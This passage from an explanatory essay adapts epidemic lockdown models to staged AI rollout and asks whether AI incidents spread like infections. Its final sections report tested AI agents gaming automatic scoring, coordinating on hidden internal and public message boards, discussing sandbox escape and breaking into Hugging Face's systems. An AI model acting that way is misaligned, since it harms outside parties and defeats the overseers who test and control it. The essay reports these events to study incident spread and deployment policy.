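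The paper tests a new open-loop plan with the same total amount of distancing that the feedback policy ended up using, and this plan leads to a similar number of deaths. Most of the advantage of feedback in that case therefore came from finding out how much distancing the epidemic required, which the original planner could not have known.

### The cost of being a week late

A planner can know every parameter and still act at the wrong time. In *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control*, Morris, Rossine and colleagues (2021) used the plain SIR model to calculate how much bad timing raises the peak, the highest number of people infected at once. Their planner tries to keep this peak as low as possible but can restrict contact for only a limited period.

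They proved that the best intervention has two phases. It first holds the reproduction number at exactly 1, so that the number of infected people stays level while the number of susceptible people falls. It then stops transmission entirely until the permitted period ends. If that period is short enough, the best intervention is full suppression throughout.

With an R₀ of 3 and cases that last 14 days, a 28-day intervention lowers the peak from about 30 percent of the population to less than 15 percent. A constant restriction at the right strength does nearly as well. Infections peak twice at the same level, once during the intervention and once afterwards. If there is no second peak, the government acted too late, because an earlier intervention of the same length would have made the first peak lower.

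Starting one week late removes almost all of the benefit. Early in this epidemic, infections grow at a rate of γ(R₀ − 1), or one seventh a day, so they multiply by about 2.7 in a week. The best plan delays the intervention until there are enough infections for it to have a large effect, so it begins while they are rising steeply.

Starting a week early also makes the outcome worse, but by less than starting late. Infections rise again after the restrictions end, though more slowly than at first because some people have become immune. The government also has time to respond to this second wave, whereas if it starts late, the peak has already happened.

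Morris and colleagues found that a weak restriction throughout the epidemic gives some protection against bad timing. A permanent cut of 25 percent in transmission lowers the reproduction number to 2.25, so infections multiply by 1.9 in a week instead of 2.7. The cut helps a late intervention a good deal but adds little to a perfectly timed one, so a planner who expects to make mistakes would include it.

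Their result also shows that measurements don't always help. They compared a planner who adjusts restrictions to the measured number of susceptible people with one who follows the path predicted beforehand. When both start at the wrong time, the planner following the predicted path does slightly better, because the other holds infections constant at whatever level they have reached, even if that level is wrong for the time remaining. A planner who could measure the whole state and recompute the best plan from there would beat both.

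### Planning for a bad case

A planner who is uncertain about the parameters could average over the possibilities. Robust control is more cautious and gives extra weight to the models in which the policy would do badly. Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis (2023) applied robust control to quarantine in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*.

Their planner considers sixteen models, each combining a high or low value of four quantities: R₀ (1.5 or 4.5), the fatality rate (0.5 or 2 percent), the effectiveness of quarantine, and the damage that quarantine does to productivity. All sixteen start with equal weight. The planner then chooses the quarantine that does best against an imagined opponent, who shifts weight towards the harmful models but pays a penalty for moving far from the original weights. In simplified form, the new weight of a model m is

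p̃(m) ∝ p(m) × e^(ℓ(m)/ξ)

Here p(m) is the original weight, ℓ(m) is the loss under that model, and ξ sets the penalty for shifting the weights. Suppose two models are equally likely and have losses of 1 and 3. If ξ is 2, the worse model's weight rises from 50 percent to 73 percent. If ξ is very large, the weights hardly move, and the planner uses the average loss.

The averaging planner starts with no quarantine, isolates about half the population around week 8 and stops by week 15. The cautious planner isolates 25 percent immediately and 60 percent by week 10, and continues until just before week 25. In a simulation where the true parameters lie in the middle of the range, infections peak at about 15 percent of the population with the averaging planner's policy and at less than 10 percent with the cautious planner's. About 1.5 percent of the population dies with the averaging policy, and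 the cautious policy lowers that share by between a quarter and half a percentage point.

Uncertainty about the economic damage has the opposite effect, since a cautious planner also worries that quarantine may be ruinous. This effect is smaller because deaths are permanent, while the model assumes that productivity recovers once quarantine ends. Caulkins and colleagues, by contrast, penalize unemployment that remains after the vaccine arrives and make reopening a business more expensive than closing it. If lockdowns did lasting economic damage, the case for erring on the strict side would be weaker.

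Barnett and colleagues limited the planner's caution by choosing ξ so that data from the epidemic could not easily rule out the pessimistic view. A statistician trying to distinguish that view from the baseline would be wrong more than 10 percent of the time.

The direction of the original mistake matters too. In the 2021 revision of their working paper, Barnett and colleagues used nine models and gave half of the weight to one of them. When that model was too mild, the averaging planner imposed far too little quarantine. Caution brought the policy close to what a fully informed planner would do, although it ended too soon. When the favoured model was correct, the cautious policy almost matched the informed one. When it was too severe, averaging already gave a long, strict quarantine, and caution made it worse. (The paper gives the true R₀ as 2.0, but also says that it is the average of the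 values considered, which would be 3.5.)

Caution therefore helps planners who tend to underestimate a threat and hurts those who tend to exaggerate it. The same asymmetry appears in other models when the goal is to keep infections under a limit. In *Control of SIR Epidemics* (2024), a strategy that overestimates the parameters and the state of the epidemic stays within the limit but takes longer to reach herd immunity, while one that underestimates them exceeds the limit. *A simple criterion to design optimal non-pharmaceutical interventions for mitigating epidemic outbreaks* reports that its rule can tolerate a 10 percent error in the strength of the restrictions if the planner hasn't underestimated R₀. However, a hard limit favours overestimates because the additional restrictions don't count against a strategy.

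Barnett and colleagues also leave out learning. Their planner shifts weight between models as the epidemic grows to guard against what might follow, never because the data have shown one model to be wrong. Manski (2020) argued in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* that the epidemiological and economic models of the time could not produce a realistically optimal policy. Manski instead proposed "adaptive policy diversification", trying different policies in different places and moving towards the ones that work. This uses the policy itself as a source of information, which none of the lockdown plans above do.

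### What a feedback rule needs

Governments used feedback during the pandemic. As *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* points out, they set restrictions based on new cases, hospital admissions and intensive-care occupancy. These signals lag infections by different amounts, and at the growth rate in the draft by Alvarez and colleagues, infections multiply by about 7.5 in two weeks and by about 21 in three.

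The delay determines how early a rule has to act. If two weeks pass between an infection and the restriction it triggers, a government that can tolerate 7,500 infected people must respond when there are 1,000. Waiting for patients to reach intensive care adds another week, which lowers the threshold to about 360. The same arithmetic would apply to any harm that grows exponentially, but AI incidents may or may not come to light fast enough for such a rule to work.

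What the signal measures also matters. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (2025) examines rules that tighten restrictions as the number of infected people rises. Across the main cost settings it considers, these rules cost several times as much as constant restrictions from the start, although they can help in some cases. A possible reason is that, in the SIR equations, the restriction needed to stop growth is the same for 100 infected people as for 100,000. A government that tightens gradually therefore bears the cost of weak measures while infections multiply, and still needs the strong ones.

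The reproduction number avoids that problem, but a value of 1 keeps infections steady at any level, including a disastrous one. *Lockdown interventions in SIR model* (2021) finds that, under certain assumptions, controlling the share of people infected is close to optimal and works better than controlling the reproduction number. Its rule lets infections rise to a chosen level, holds them there and lifts the lockdown at herd immunity. The reproduction number is 1 during the holding phase, so the two approaches differ mainly in whether anyone has chosen the level. A sensible rule would use both the share of people infected and the reproduction number.

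The control also has to work quickly, and most of these models assume it does by letting the planner change contact or employment overnight. Caulkins and colleagues instead treat employment as a state variable, and their planner controls only how fast it changes. They do this because a government outside a command economy cannot set employment directly, and because closed firms need time to find suppliers and staff again. Fatigue weakens the control further, so a lockdown achieves less if it follows a long one.

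Reacting quickly does not help if the control is too weak. With the weak lockdown in the draft by Alvarez and colleagues, a feedback rule that targets a reproduction number just below 1 would immediately set the lockdown to its maximum and keep it there, and infections would still grow.

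## The reopening model rewritten for an AI rollout

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers has more control than the governments in these lockdown models, because it can cut access to zero. In that respect, the reopening model might suit an AI rollout better than it suited the pandemic. The version below is an illustration with invented numbers. It helps show which features of an epidemic make a gradual reopening optimal, and whether a new AI system shares them.

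### Matching the parts

Most parts of the model in Mansilla's *How to manage the post pandemic opening?* have a rough counterpart:

| Reopening an economy | Rolling out an AI system |
|---|---|
| People allowed to work, a | Rollout share, u |
| People in quarantine, on wards and in intensive care | Incident load, x |
| Output, Ba^σ | Benefit of use, Bu − ½cu² |
| Daily cost of each patient | Monthly cost of each active incident, d |
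| Infections among workers, ν_a a² | Incidents that arise from use, κu |
| Infections between workers and people in quarantine, ν_qa qa | Incidents that earlier incidents cause, βux |
| Rates at which patients move on, ν | Repair rate, γ |

The rollout share is the easiest part of the model to match. The EU's code of practice for AI developers, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, lists staged access as an example of a safety measure. A developer might start with vetted users, then widen access "based on post-market monitoring", which is a feedback rule. Companies that sign the code also agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if they find its risks unacceptable.

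A single number between 0 and 1 still simplifies what developers do. In its preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI limited who could use the models and ran automatic checks that withheld some answers about biology and hacking. Two releases with the same number of users can therefore carry quite different risks.

The three groups of patients become one stock, because AI incidents don't pass through a fixed series of stages as Mansilla's patients do. The drawback is that d averages over incidents that may differ enormously in severity.

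The new benefit formula replaces a Cobb–Douglas function, under which the marginal product of labor is infinite when nobody is working, so the planner never sends everybody home. In the new formula, an extra unit of access is worth B − cu, which is finite even when nobody has access, so the best plan may be not to release the system at all.

Infections among workers grow with the square of the number of workers, since each infection involves two people. An AI incident can arise from one person using one system, so incidents in the model are proportional to use. If AI agents working for different people often harmed one another, the model would also need a term in u². Without spread, that term would lower the best level of access but give no reason to change that level over time.

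The term βux covers incidents that lead to others, as when people copy a successful attack. It is the least certain part of the model, although Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* that past incidents help predict further ones in AI agents' work.

Company incident reports provide some real dates for estimating the repair rate. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three faults in the company's coding tool in the spring of 2026, which lasted 34, 15 and 4 days. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, an earlier fault began on 5 August 2025, and the company deployed a fix 30 days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update on 25 April that made ChatGPT too eager to please, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

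The illustration's average repair time of one month is towards the slow end of that range. But the sample includes only faults that a company found and fixed, so it leaves out any that are still active. The early figures from the Wuhan intensive-care unit were too low for a similar reason. Fixing a fault also doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. A programmer may still be using bad code long after the tool that wrote it works properly again.

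### The rule for access

The developer chooses u, between 0 and 1, to maximize

∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) [Bu − ½cu² − dx] dt

while the incident load follows

dx/dt = κu + βux − γx

The Hamiltonian, with everything valued at the current date as in the pond example, is

H = Bu − ½cu² − dx − λ(κu + βux − γx)

Setting its derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = [B − λ(κ + βx)]/c

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the best choice is the nearer limit. κ + βx is the number of new incidents each unit of access causes per month, and λ is the cost of each incident. Access should therefore be narrower when use is riskier, when incidents cost more, or, if β is above zero, when many incidents are already active.

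The shadow cost follows

dλ/dt = (r + γ − βu)λ − d

This is the pond's equation with one extra term. Each active incident causes βu others a month and lasts 1/γ months on average, so the reproduction number is βu/γ. The shadow cost rises with this number.

Since the plan has no final date, the condition that λ must not grow without limit replaces the condition λ(T) = 0.

Time is in months. Let B = c = 40, d = 2, κ = 10, γ = 1 and r = 0.01, a discount rate of about 12 percent a year. Full access is then worth 20 a month. If incidents don't spread, full access eventually leads to 10 active incidents, which together do 20 a month in harm. A full release therefore roughly breaks even, and the developer can do better by restricting access.

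### Without spread

Suppose first that β is zero. The shadow cost is then constant at d/(r + γ), or 1.98, which is slightly less than the cost of an incident that lasts exactly one month in which d is 2. The best rollout share is

u = (40 − 1.98 × 10)/40 = 0.505

The developer should set use at this level on the first day and keep it there. The incident load climbs from zero to about 3.2 after a month and eventually to 5, but the best level of use stays the same. Half of the possible use causes half of the incidents but brings three quarters of the possible benefit, because the first uses are the most valuable.

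A developer who began with 10 active incidents would choose the same 0.505. Those incidents do harm, but in this version they don't cause new ones, and restricting access would not end them sooner. The best feedback rule therefore ignores the incident load.

If a planner gave the model a final date, the result would look like a staged rollout. In a two-year plan with no penalty for incidents remaining at the end, access would stay close to half for about 21 months and then rise to full. The factory's schedule ends with the same false opening.

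The best rollout share depends heavily on how long incidents last. If they average 18 days, as the three faults of spring 2026 did, the shadow cost falls to about 1.2 and the best rollout share rises to about 0.7. A permanent incident that costs 2 a month has a discounted cost of 200, about a hundred times that of an ordinary one. If one incident in a hundred is permanent, the average cost doubles to 3.96 and the best rollout share falls from 0.505 to 0.01.

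That last result depends partly on the low discount rate and on the assumption that permanent incidents incur the full monthly cost forever. But it suggests that a developer who estimates γ from faults that engineers have fixed could get the most important part of the calculation wrong.

### With spread

When β is 0.5, each incident at full access leads to 0.5 more on average. The best plan settles at a rollout share of 0.31 with 3.7 active incidents. The reproduction number at that share is 0.15, so each incident that arises from use leads to a total of 1.18, including itself.

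Such a small amount of spread lowers access by two fifths because it enters the rule twice. Each incident does about 18 percent more harm when we count the incidents it causes, and each unit of access produces about 18 percent more incidents because it also spreads those already active. Together, these effects raise the incident harm per unit of access from 19.8 to 27.6, while the first unit of access brings a benefit of 40.

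The starting point now matters, as a numerical solution of the two equations shows:

| Months since start | Access, starting with no incidents | Active incidents | Access, starting with 10 incidents | Active incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.16 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 3.3 | 0.29 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 3.8 |

The developer who starts with 10 incidents opens access gradually, as a government would after a wave of infection. The developer of a new system, with no incidents yet, starts with wider access and tightens it as incidents build up, because use is safest when there are no incidents to spread.

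One feedback rule produces both columns. Access starts at 0.40 when the load is zero and falls by about 0.025 for every active incident, until the developer closes the system at about 17 incidents. A developer who ignored the spread and held access at 0.505 would gain the equivalent of 1.8 a month from a new system, compared with 3.2 under the best plan.

Mangasarian's and Arrow's conditions both fail here because of the product ux, just as they failed for Mansilla because of the product of workers and people in quarantine. But with only one state, it is easy to calculate the best access for every incident load, and that is a sufficient test of optimality. There is only one level at which the load and the shadow cost both stay constant, so these paths have no alternative like the sustained lockdown, which was the alternative to the double lockdown.

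The plan also keeps the reproduction number lower than the lockdown plans do. If β were 2, incidents would grow without limit at full access, and the best plan would settle at a rollout share of about 0.125 and a reproduction number of 0.25. A planner who followed the epidemic literature might aim for a reproduction number just below 1. The best plan stays further below 1 because use keeps producing new incidents, and each would start a very long chain if the reproduction number were near 1.

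### Why economies reopen gradually

A government that reopens after a first wave starts with many infected people, and Mansilla's rule lets more of the workforce return as the number in quarantine falls. Similarly, the planner in *Taming the spread of an epidemics by lockdown policies* (2020) first lets the epidemic run, then imposes a strict lockdown, and relaxes it substantially once infections are falling.

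A new AI system has no existing incidents to reduce. The closest counterpart to a reopening is re-releasing a system that the developer withdrew because of incidents, if some of those incidents are still active and can spread. A first release is more like the start of an epidemic, when the planner in Alvarez and colleagues' model imposes no lockdown for two weeks.

Gradual reopening also makes sense in an epidemic because preventing an infection becomes less valuable as immunity builds up or a vaccine gets closer. The AI version has no equivalent so far, because a system that has caused many incidents is just as likely to cause the next one.

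The model still produces no staged rollout if the harm from each incident varies with the level of access. A fault in the service itself, for example, does more damage when people use the service more. One such fault, which began in August 2025, at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 model. After a routine change in how the company distributed traffic between its servers, it affected 16 percent in the worst hour.

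If incidents don't spread and the monthly cost is dux instead of dx, the best plan for a new system starts access at 0.71 and tightens it to 0.50 as incidents accumulate. If the system already has 10 incidents, the best plan starts access at 0.29 and then loosens it. The number of existing incidents therefore matters whenever they make further use more harmful, whether or not they spread, but a new system still gets its widest access on the first day.

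### When staging pays

A gradual rollout does become optimal if the system itself gets safer. Suppose again that incidents don't spread, but that κ starts at 18 and falls by about a tenth each month, so that κ = 18e^(−0.1t). The shadow cost of an incident remains 1.98, since it depends on how long incidents last and what they cost. The rule becomes

u = 1 − 0.89e^(−0.1t)

The rollout share begins at 0.11 and reaches 0.51 after six months and 0.73 after a year. If κ began at 30 instead, even the most valuable uses would at first cause more harm than benefit, so the developer would wait four months and then raise the share gradually from zero.

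The number of incidents is a poor guide along this path. New incidents rise from 2 a month at launch to 5 at six months, then fall to 4 by the end of the year. A developer who tightened access whenever incidents increased would tighten it in the same months when the plan is to widen it. The developer should instead watch the incident rate, here κ, which falls throughout.

Work on safeguards would partly account for a fall in κ. During the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI had a process for reproducing and fixing newly discovered jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and adding them to its tests. It also expected feedback from the first users to improve its safeguards before the wider release. After the faults of 2026, Anthropic promised to gradually roll out any change that might make its coding tool less intelligent, in order to catch problems earlier.

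The formula assumes that κ falls over time regardless of who uses the system. That fits when engineers are working through a list of known weaknesses. But if κ falls only because users run into faults, or if early use only helps the developer estimate κ, access has an additional value that the rule omits. A new model can also suddenly raise κ again, and the plan then has to restart from the higher level.

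A fault can also go undetected in a small first stage. Anthropic was already trying changes on small "canary" groups before the 2025 faults, but its usual tests missed the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Developers sometimes stage releases for reasons unrelated to incidents. OpenAI limited a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol to selected customers while it added computing capacity. A developer in that position would widen access gradually even if κ were zero, so a staged release doesn't by itself show that the developer expects the system to become safer.

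### If the developer is wrong about κ

Whether the constant plan of 0.505 is safe depends on κ, even though the plan leaves half of the possible use unserved. The table shows what happens if the developer assumes 10 incidents a month at full access and the true number is different. Each gain is the steady monthly amount with the same discounted value as the plan's gains over time, for a system that starts with no incidents and no spread.

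| True κ | Best rollout share | Gain under the best plan | Gain at 0.505 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.0 | −4.9 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.0 | −14.9 |

If κ is actually 20, the developer loses 4.9 a month instead of gaining the 5.1 it expected, and it should hardly have released the system at all. An error of 5 in κ, in either direction, leaves the developer about 1.2 a month worse off than under the best plan, and an error of 10 makes that shortfall four times as large.

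When κ is above 20, the best plan is zero access, which yields zero gain, while each further increase in κ adds to the harm under the plan in force. The losses from underestimating κ therefore outgrow any losses from overestimating it, which are limited because access can't rise above 1 and κ can't fall below zero.

Feedback on the incident load doesn't automatically correct this mistake. The rule for the case without spread contains no x, so a developer who measured x perfectly but kept the wrong κ would stay at 0.505. Cornfeld and colleagues' feedback policy avoided this problem because its target hardly depended on the parameters. Here the right level of access depends directly on κ, so the developer has to use the incident count to revise κ. After one month there would be about six active incidents instead of the expected three, which is suspicious but could be chance.

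### When better AI means less deployment

A more capable system changes both the benefits and the risks of access. In the illustration without spread, suppose a new model raises B by 10 percent, from 40 to 44. If it also causes more incidents, the best rollout share rises as long as κ increases by less than about 20 percent, and falls if κ increases by more. κ can grow by a larger percentage than B before the best share falls because the harm from incidents per unit of access starts at only half the value of the first unit.

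Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, calls such a fall a "deployment paradox" and derives it for a firm that also decides how much to spend on security. The model is static, meaning that the firm makes one decision and nothing carries over to the next period. The firm chooses its deployment α, an index with no upper limit, and its security spending s to maximize

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + s)] × ℓαθ − s

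Here θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how well the firm is organized to use it, and ℓ is the severity of a breach. (Choi writes λ for ℓ and d for s, but those letters already have other meanings here.) The first two terms are the productive benefit. The probability of a breach is α/(α + s), which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach, ℓαθ, rises with capability.

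To get the most from a more capable AI system, a firm gives it access to more data, connects it to more of its other systems and lets it make more decisions. This increases the damage an attacker can do by taking over the AI, because the attacker gets all of that authority if the firm's controls can't limit it.

For a given deployment, the firm spends on security until another unit of spending reduces the expected damage by exactly one unit. This gives

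s = α(√(ℓθ) − 1)

provided that ℓθ is above 1. The probability of a breach is then 1/√(ℓθ), whatever the level of deployment, because a firm that deploys twice as widely also spends twice as much on defence. Each unit of deployment costs √(ℓθ) in expected damage and √(ℓθ) − 1 in security. Subtracting both from the benefit leads to the best deployment:

α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(ℓθ)

A small increase in capability, θ, raises the first term by the same amount and the security burden by √(ℓ/θ) times that amount. When θ is smaller than ℓ, the burden grows faster than the first term, so the firm deploys less as capability rises. Once θ exceeds ℓ, deployment rises with capability again. If ℓθ is 1 or less, the firm spends nothing on security, and its deployment, μ + θ(1 − ℓ), falls with capability whenever ℓ is above 1.

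To illustrate, Choi sets ℓ from IBM's figures for the average cost of a data breach in 2024. The average for all industries, $4.88 million, counts as 1. Retail, at $3.48 million, gets 0.71 and healthcare, at $9.77 million, gets 2. With μ at 2, the best deployment is:

| Capability θ | Retail | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 1.10 |
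| 5 | 4.23 | 1.68 |

The healthcare firm deploys a third less when capability rises from 0.5 to 2, and its maximum profit, α²/2, falls by more than half, from 1.13 to 0.50. If the firm can choose, it will keep the old system and would switch only to one with a capability above 4.5.

A firm can reject an upgrade even after the paradox has ended. In financial services, where ℓ is 1.25, deployment is already increasing again at a capability of 2. But profit at that level is only 1.69, compared with 1.76 for the old system at a capability of 0.5, so the firm would do better to keep the old system.

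These figures illustrate the model and are not estimates for real hospitals or banks. Counting the global average breach cost as 1 is a choice, and a different scale would change every threshold. Choi also notes that no existing dataset records how much authority firms give to AI systems of different capability.

The paradox requires authority to grow with capability. If a firm can improve its AI without giving it more access, damage no longer depends on θ and better AI always means more deployment. The paradox also requires breaches to be severe enough (ℓ above 1) and capability to still be below ℓ. In the main version, ℓ is also less than μ + 1. If ℓ were higher, the firm would deploy nothing over some range of capability.

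The evidence that firms meet the first condition is indirect. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. This shows that many agents have too much authority, but not that more capable agents have more.

The model also leaves out any help AI might give defenders. A more capable system might detect intrusions or enforce access rules better, which would lower ℓ as θ rises and could remove the paradox. But the attackers in the model never adapt either. If they gained from the same advances, the range in which better AI reduces deployment could widen.

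Harm to outsiders makes the best deployment even smaller. Suppose a breach at a financial firm costs its customers and partners as much as it costs the firm. At a capability of 2, the firm chooses a deployment of 1.84. A planner who counted everyone's losses and controlled both deployment and security would choose 0.53. A regulator who could limit deployment but not set security spending would allow only 0.26, because the firm would spend too little on protecting others.

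For that reason, Choi treats limits on deployment as a fallback and prefers rules that reduce the damage a breach can do, such as giving each system only the access its task requires. In the illustrative rollout model, these rules would lower d, the monthly cost of an incident. Halving d from 2 to 1 would raise the best rollout share without spread from 0.505 to 0.75. It would also help a developer who had κ wrong. If κ were actually 20, a rollout share of 0.505 would then gain 5.1 a month instead of losing 4.9.

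## Whether AI incidents spread like infections

In the rewritten rollout model, the best level of access depends heavily on the spread term β. This term is above zero only if one AI incident causes another, and a count of incidents can't show whether that happens.

### Three patterns in a count

Some incidents are independent failures. Each use of a system carries a small risk, and some failures cluster by chance alone. If independent incidents average three a month, about one month in twelve will have six or more.

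Other incidents have a common cause, such as one flawed model that many people use. A fault in Anthropic's service in August 2025 gave many users bad answers, but one user's bad answer did not cause another's.

In contagion, a failure causes further failures. Someone copies a successful attack, or one AI agent builds on another's false result.

If a single incident had never occurred, some later incidents would not have occurred either under contagion, but the rest would have happened anyway if they had a common cause or were independent. In the rollout model, only contagion belongs in β. A common cause raises κ, the number of incidents that use produces, for as long as the flaw lasts.

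Contagion and shared flaws also require different remedies. Withdrawing a flawed version stops it from causing new incidents, but contagion can continue if harmful material is still circulating. Cutting contact between systems stops contagion but does not fix a flaw they share.

### The Hawkes process

Yan and colleagues describe incidents in AI agents' work with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of later ones. They distinguish two types. A state incident is a false account of the project or its surroundings, and an action incident is an action that the agent is unable or not allowed to take. The rate of incidents of type i at time t is

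h_i(t) = μ_i(t) + Σ_j ∫₀ᵗ φ_ij(t − s) dN_j(s)

(They write λ for this rate, but λ already means the shadow cost here.)

The first term, μ_i, is the background rate of incidents that occur without an earlier one triggering them. N_j counts the incidents of type j so far, and the integral adds a contribution from each. That contribution, φ_ij(t − s), is the amount by which an incident of type j at time s raises the rate of type i at time t, and it shrinks over time. The sum Σ_j covers both types because a false claim may lead to more false claims or to a wrong action.

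Suppose there is only one type of incident, with a background rate of 0.1 an hour. Each incident initially adds 0.3 an hour to the rate, and this addition decays at a rate of 0.6 per hour. An incident then leads directly to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 others on average, which is the reproduction number. The long-run rate is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 an hour, so earlier incidents trigger half of all incidents.

In the full version, μ and φ also depend on how carefully a human checks the work. Yan and colleagues assume that checking weakens the spread, but they don't test this with their data.

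### What past incidents predict

The data come from two archives. AgentLogs records AI agents writing software, and Yan and colleagues labeled the errors in 163 of its sessions, from five code repositories. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place even though an earlier search had found the correct location. It later reported that a setup step was missing, although it had already inspected the code containing that step.

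They fitted one model with incident history and one without, then scored both on 78 held-out sessions containing 52 incidents. The model without history still used the repository, error type, and session age.

The other archive, ODCV-Bench, contains 950 runs in which agents work through tasks with conflicting goals and constraints. The runs include 9,017 decisions, of which 270 failed. ODCV-Bench doesn't give the time of each step, so here the models predict only whether a given decision fails.

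| Prediction | Gain from incident history | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions: when incidents occur | 10.0 nats | 3.0 to 17.6 |
| Coding sessions: when they occur and of which type | 15.3 nats | 6.1 to 25.2 |
| Benchmark runs: whether a decision fails | 4.2 nats per 1,000 decisions | 1.9 to 7.0 |

A nat is a logarithmic unit. A gain of one nat means that the model with history made the actual outcome about 2.7 times as likely as the other model did. The gain of 10 nats over 52 incidents averages about 0.19 nats per incident, or a 21 percent improvement in likelihood. The benchmark's gain is about 15 percent per failure, so history helps modestly in both cases.

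Yan and colleagues call the analyses exploratory. They selected the coding sessions, the error labels are provisional, and an error may have occurred before anyone could detect it. They also chose the larger test set after trying earlier versions of the model. The intervals understate the real uncertainty because they leave out the uncertainty from the labels and from that search.

In the equation above, a past incident can only raise the rate, but the models used for prediction also allow it to lower the rate. The gains therefore show that past incidents help predict future ones, but not that each incident makes the next one more likely.

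### Why clustering does not prove causation

Even a clearly positive effect could come from a common cause. Suppose a company runs a sound version of its system half the time, with one incident a month, and a faulty version the other half, with nine a month. No incident causes another. The average is five a month, but nine in ten incidents happen under the faulty version, so anyone who has just seen one should expect a current rate of 8.2 a month. A Hawkes model fitted to the incident dates would wrongly show strong contagion.

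Coding sessions may differ in the same way. A hard task can produce one error after another even if no error contributes to the next. The repository and the age of the session capture only part of that difficulty. The benchmark comparison is stronger here because it accounts for the model and the scenario, but a run can still go badly for other reasons.

Proving that one error causes others requires introducing an error and seeing what follows. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong steps into the text a model was working from. The model became less accurate on later steps, and larger models had the same problem. The versions they tested that reason before answering did not. Errors can therefore spread within a task, though perhaps not in every kind of model.

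Yan and colleagues also simulated a supervisor who decides when a human should take over from an agent. The supervisor did better with incident history than without it. But they built contagion into the simulation, so this result can't show that real incidents spread.

All of this concerns one agent making several errors in one task. The spread term in the rollout model represents an incident in one place causing another elsewhere, which requires some form of contact between the agents or their users.

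### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant most of the agents to work in isolation, but they had found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first message to a training run on 12 May. By 4 July the agents' activity had overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

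Two staff members of METR, which independently evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the new board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack.

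The test required each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scoring instead, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

Much of this points to a common cause. About 95 percent of the agents ran the same unreleased research model. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, which makes up only 22 percent of the test. The agents also invented a message board more than once. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a smaller one five hours earlier, and both appeared after OpenAI had erased the old messages.

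The problem returned within days of the board being wiped, so the old messages were not its only cause. It came back because the same model was still facing the same kind of task on a shared service. OpenAI suspects that the behavior came from letting agents work in teams during training.

The attack itself looks much more like contagion. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from a Hugging Face server, and another posted it on the board. The share of the board's agents taking part rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent by that afternoon. The agents' written reasoning is more direct evidence of contagion than the timing. One agent noted that it should not do unauthorized harm to real systems and paused, but carried on after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to join, so exposure didn't always lead to adoption.

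One mistake that prolonged the episode may have come from both a common cause and spread between agents. Most agents already had the right answer to their task but assumed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Some agents had picked up the idea from the published paper about the test and then repeated it on the board.

METR's figures still aren't enough to estimate a reproduction number. The number of agents on the board grew partly because OpenAI launched more on 10 and 11 July. It fell when many agents stopped at once early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, so we can learn little about recovery from the decline.

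METR's records also cover only agents that used the board, out of at least tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Comparing them with similar agents that never found the board would better show how much the messages changed the agents' behavior. Finally, the investigators had so much text that they relied on AI agents to analyze most of it, and they caught those agents making several errors.

### The board on a German wiki

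OpenAI's agents also used a public message board on a little-used German programming wiki that anyone can edit. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents there. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, under 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The number of agents could be quite different, since one agent may use several names and several agents may share one.

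According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, and their activity fell to zero on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut them down. Messages may have drawn in more and more agents that week, or OpenAI may have started a large batch of tests, and the dates fit both explanations.

It is also unclear how so many agents converged on one obscure website. Agents on the internal board at least used the same service and could see traces of each other's activity. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) list several possible explanations for convergence on shared boards in general: an unrecognized channel between the agents, something in their common task materials, independent discovery, or information already on the public web. They conclude that we can't tell these apart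 from the convergence alone.

The researchers later found that agents had used other websites too. They think these agents were a separate group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, according to a follow-up article in Fortune (2026). If so, neither case spread from the other, though both may stem from how OpenAI trained the models.

### An epidemic model of AI agents

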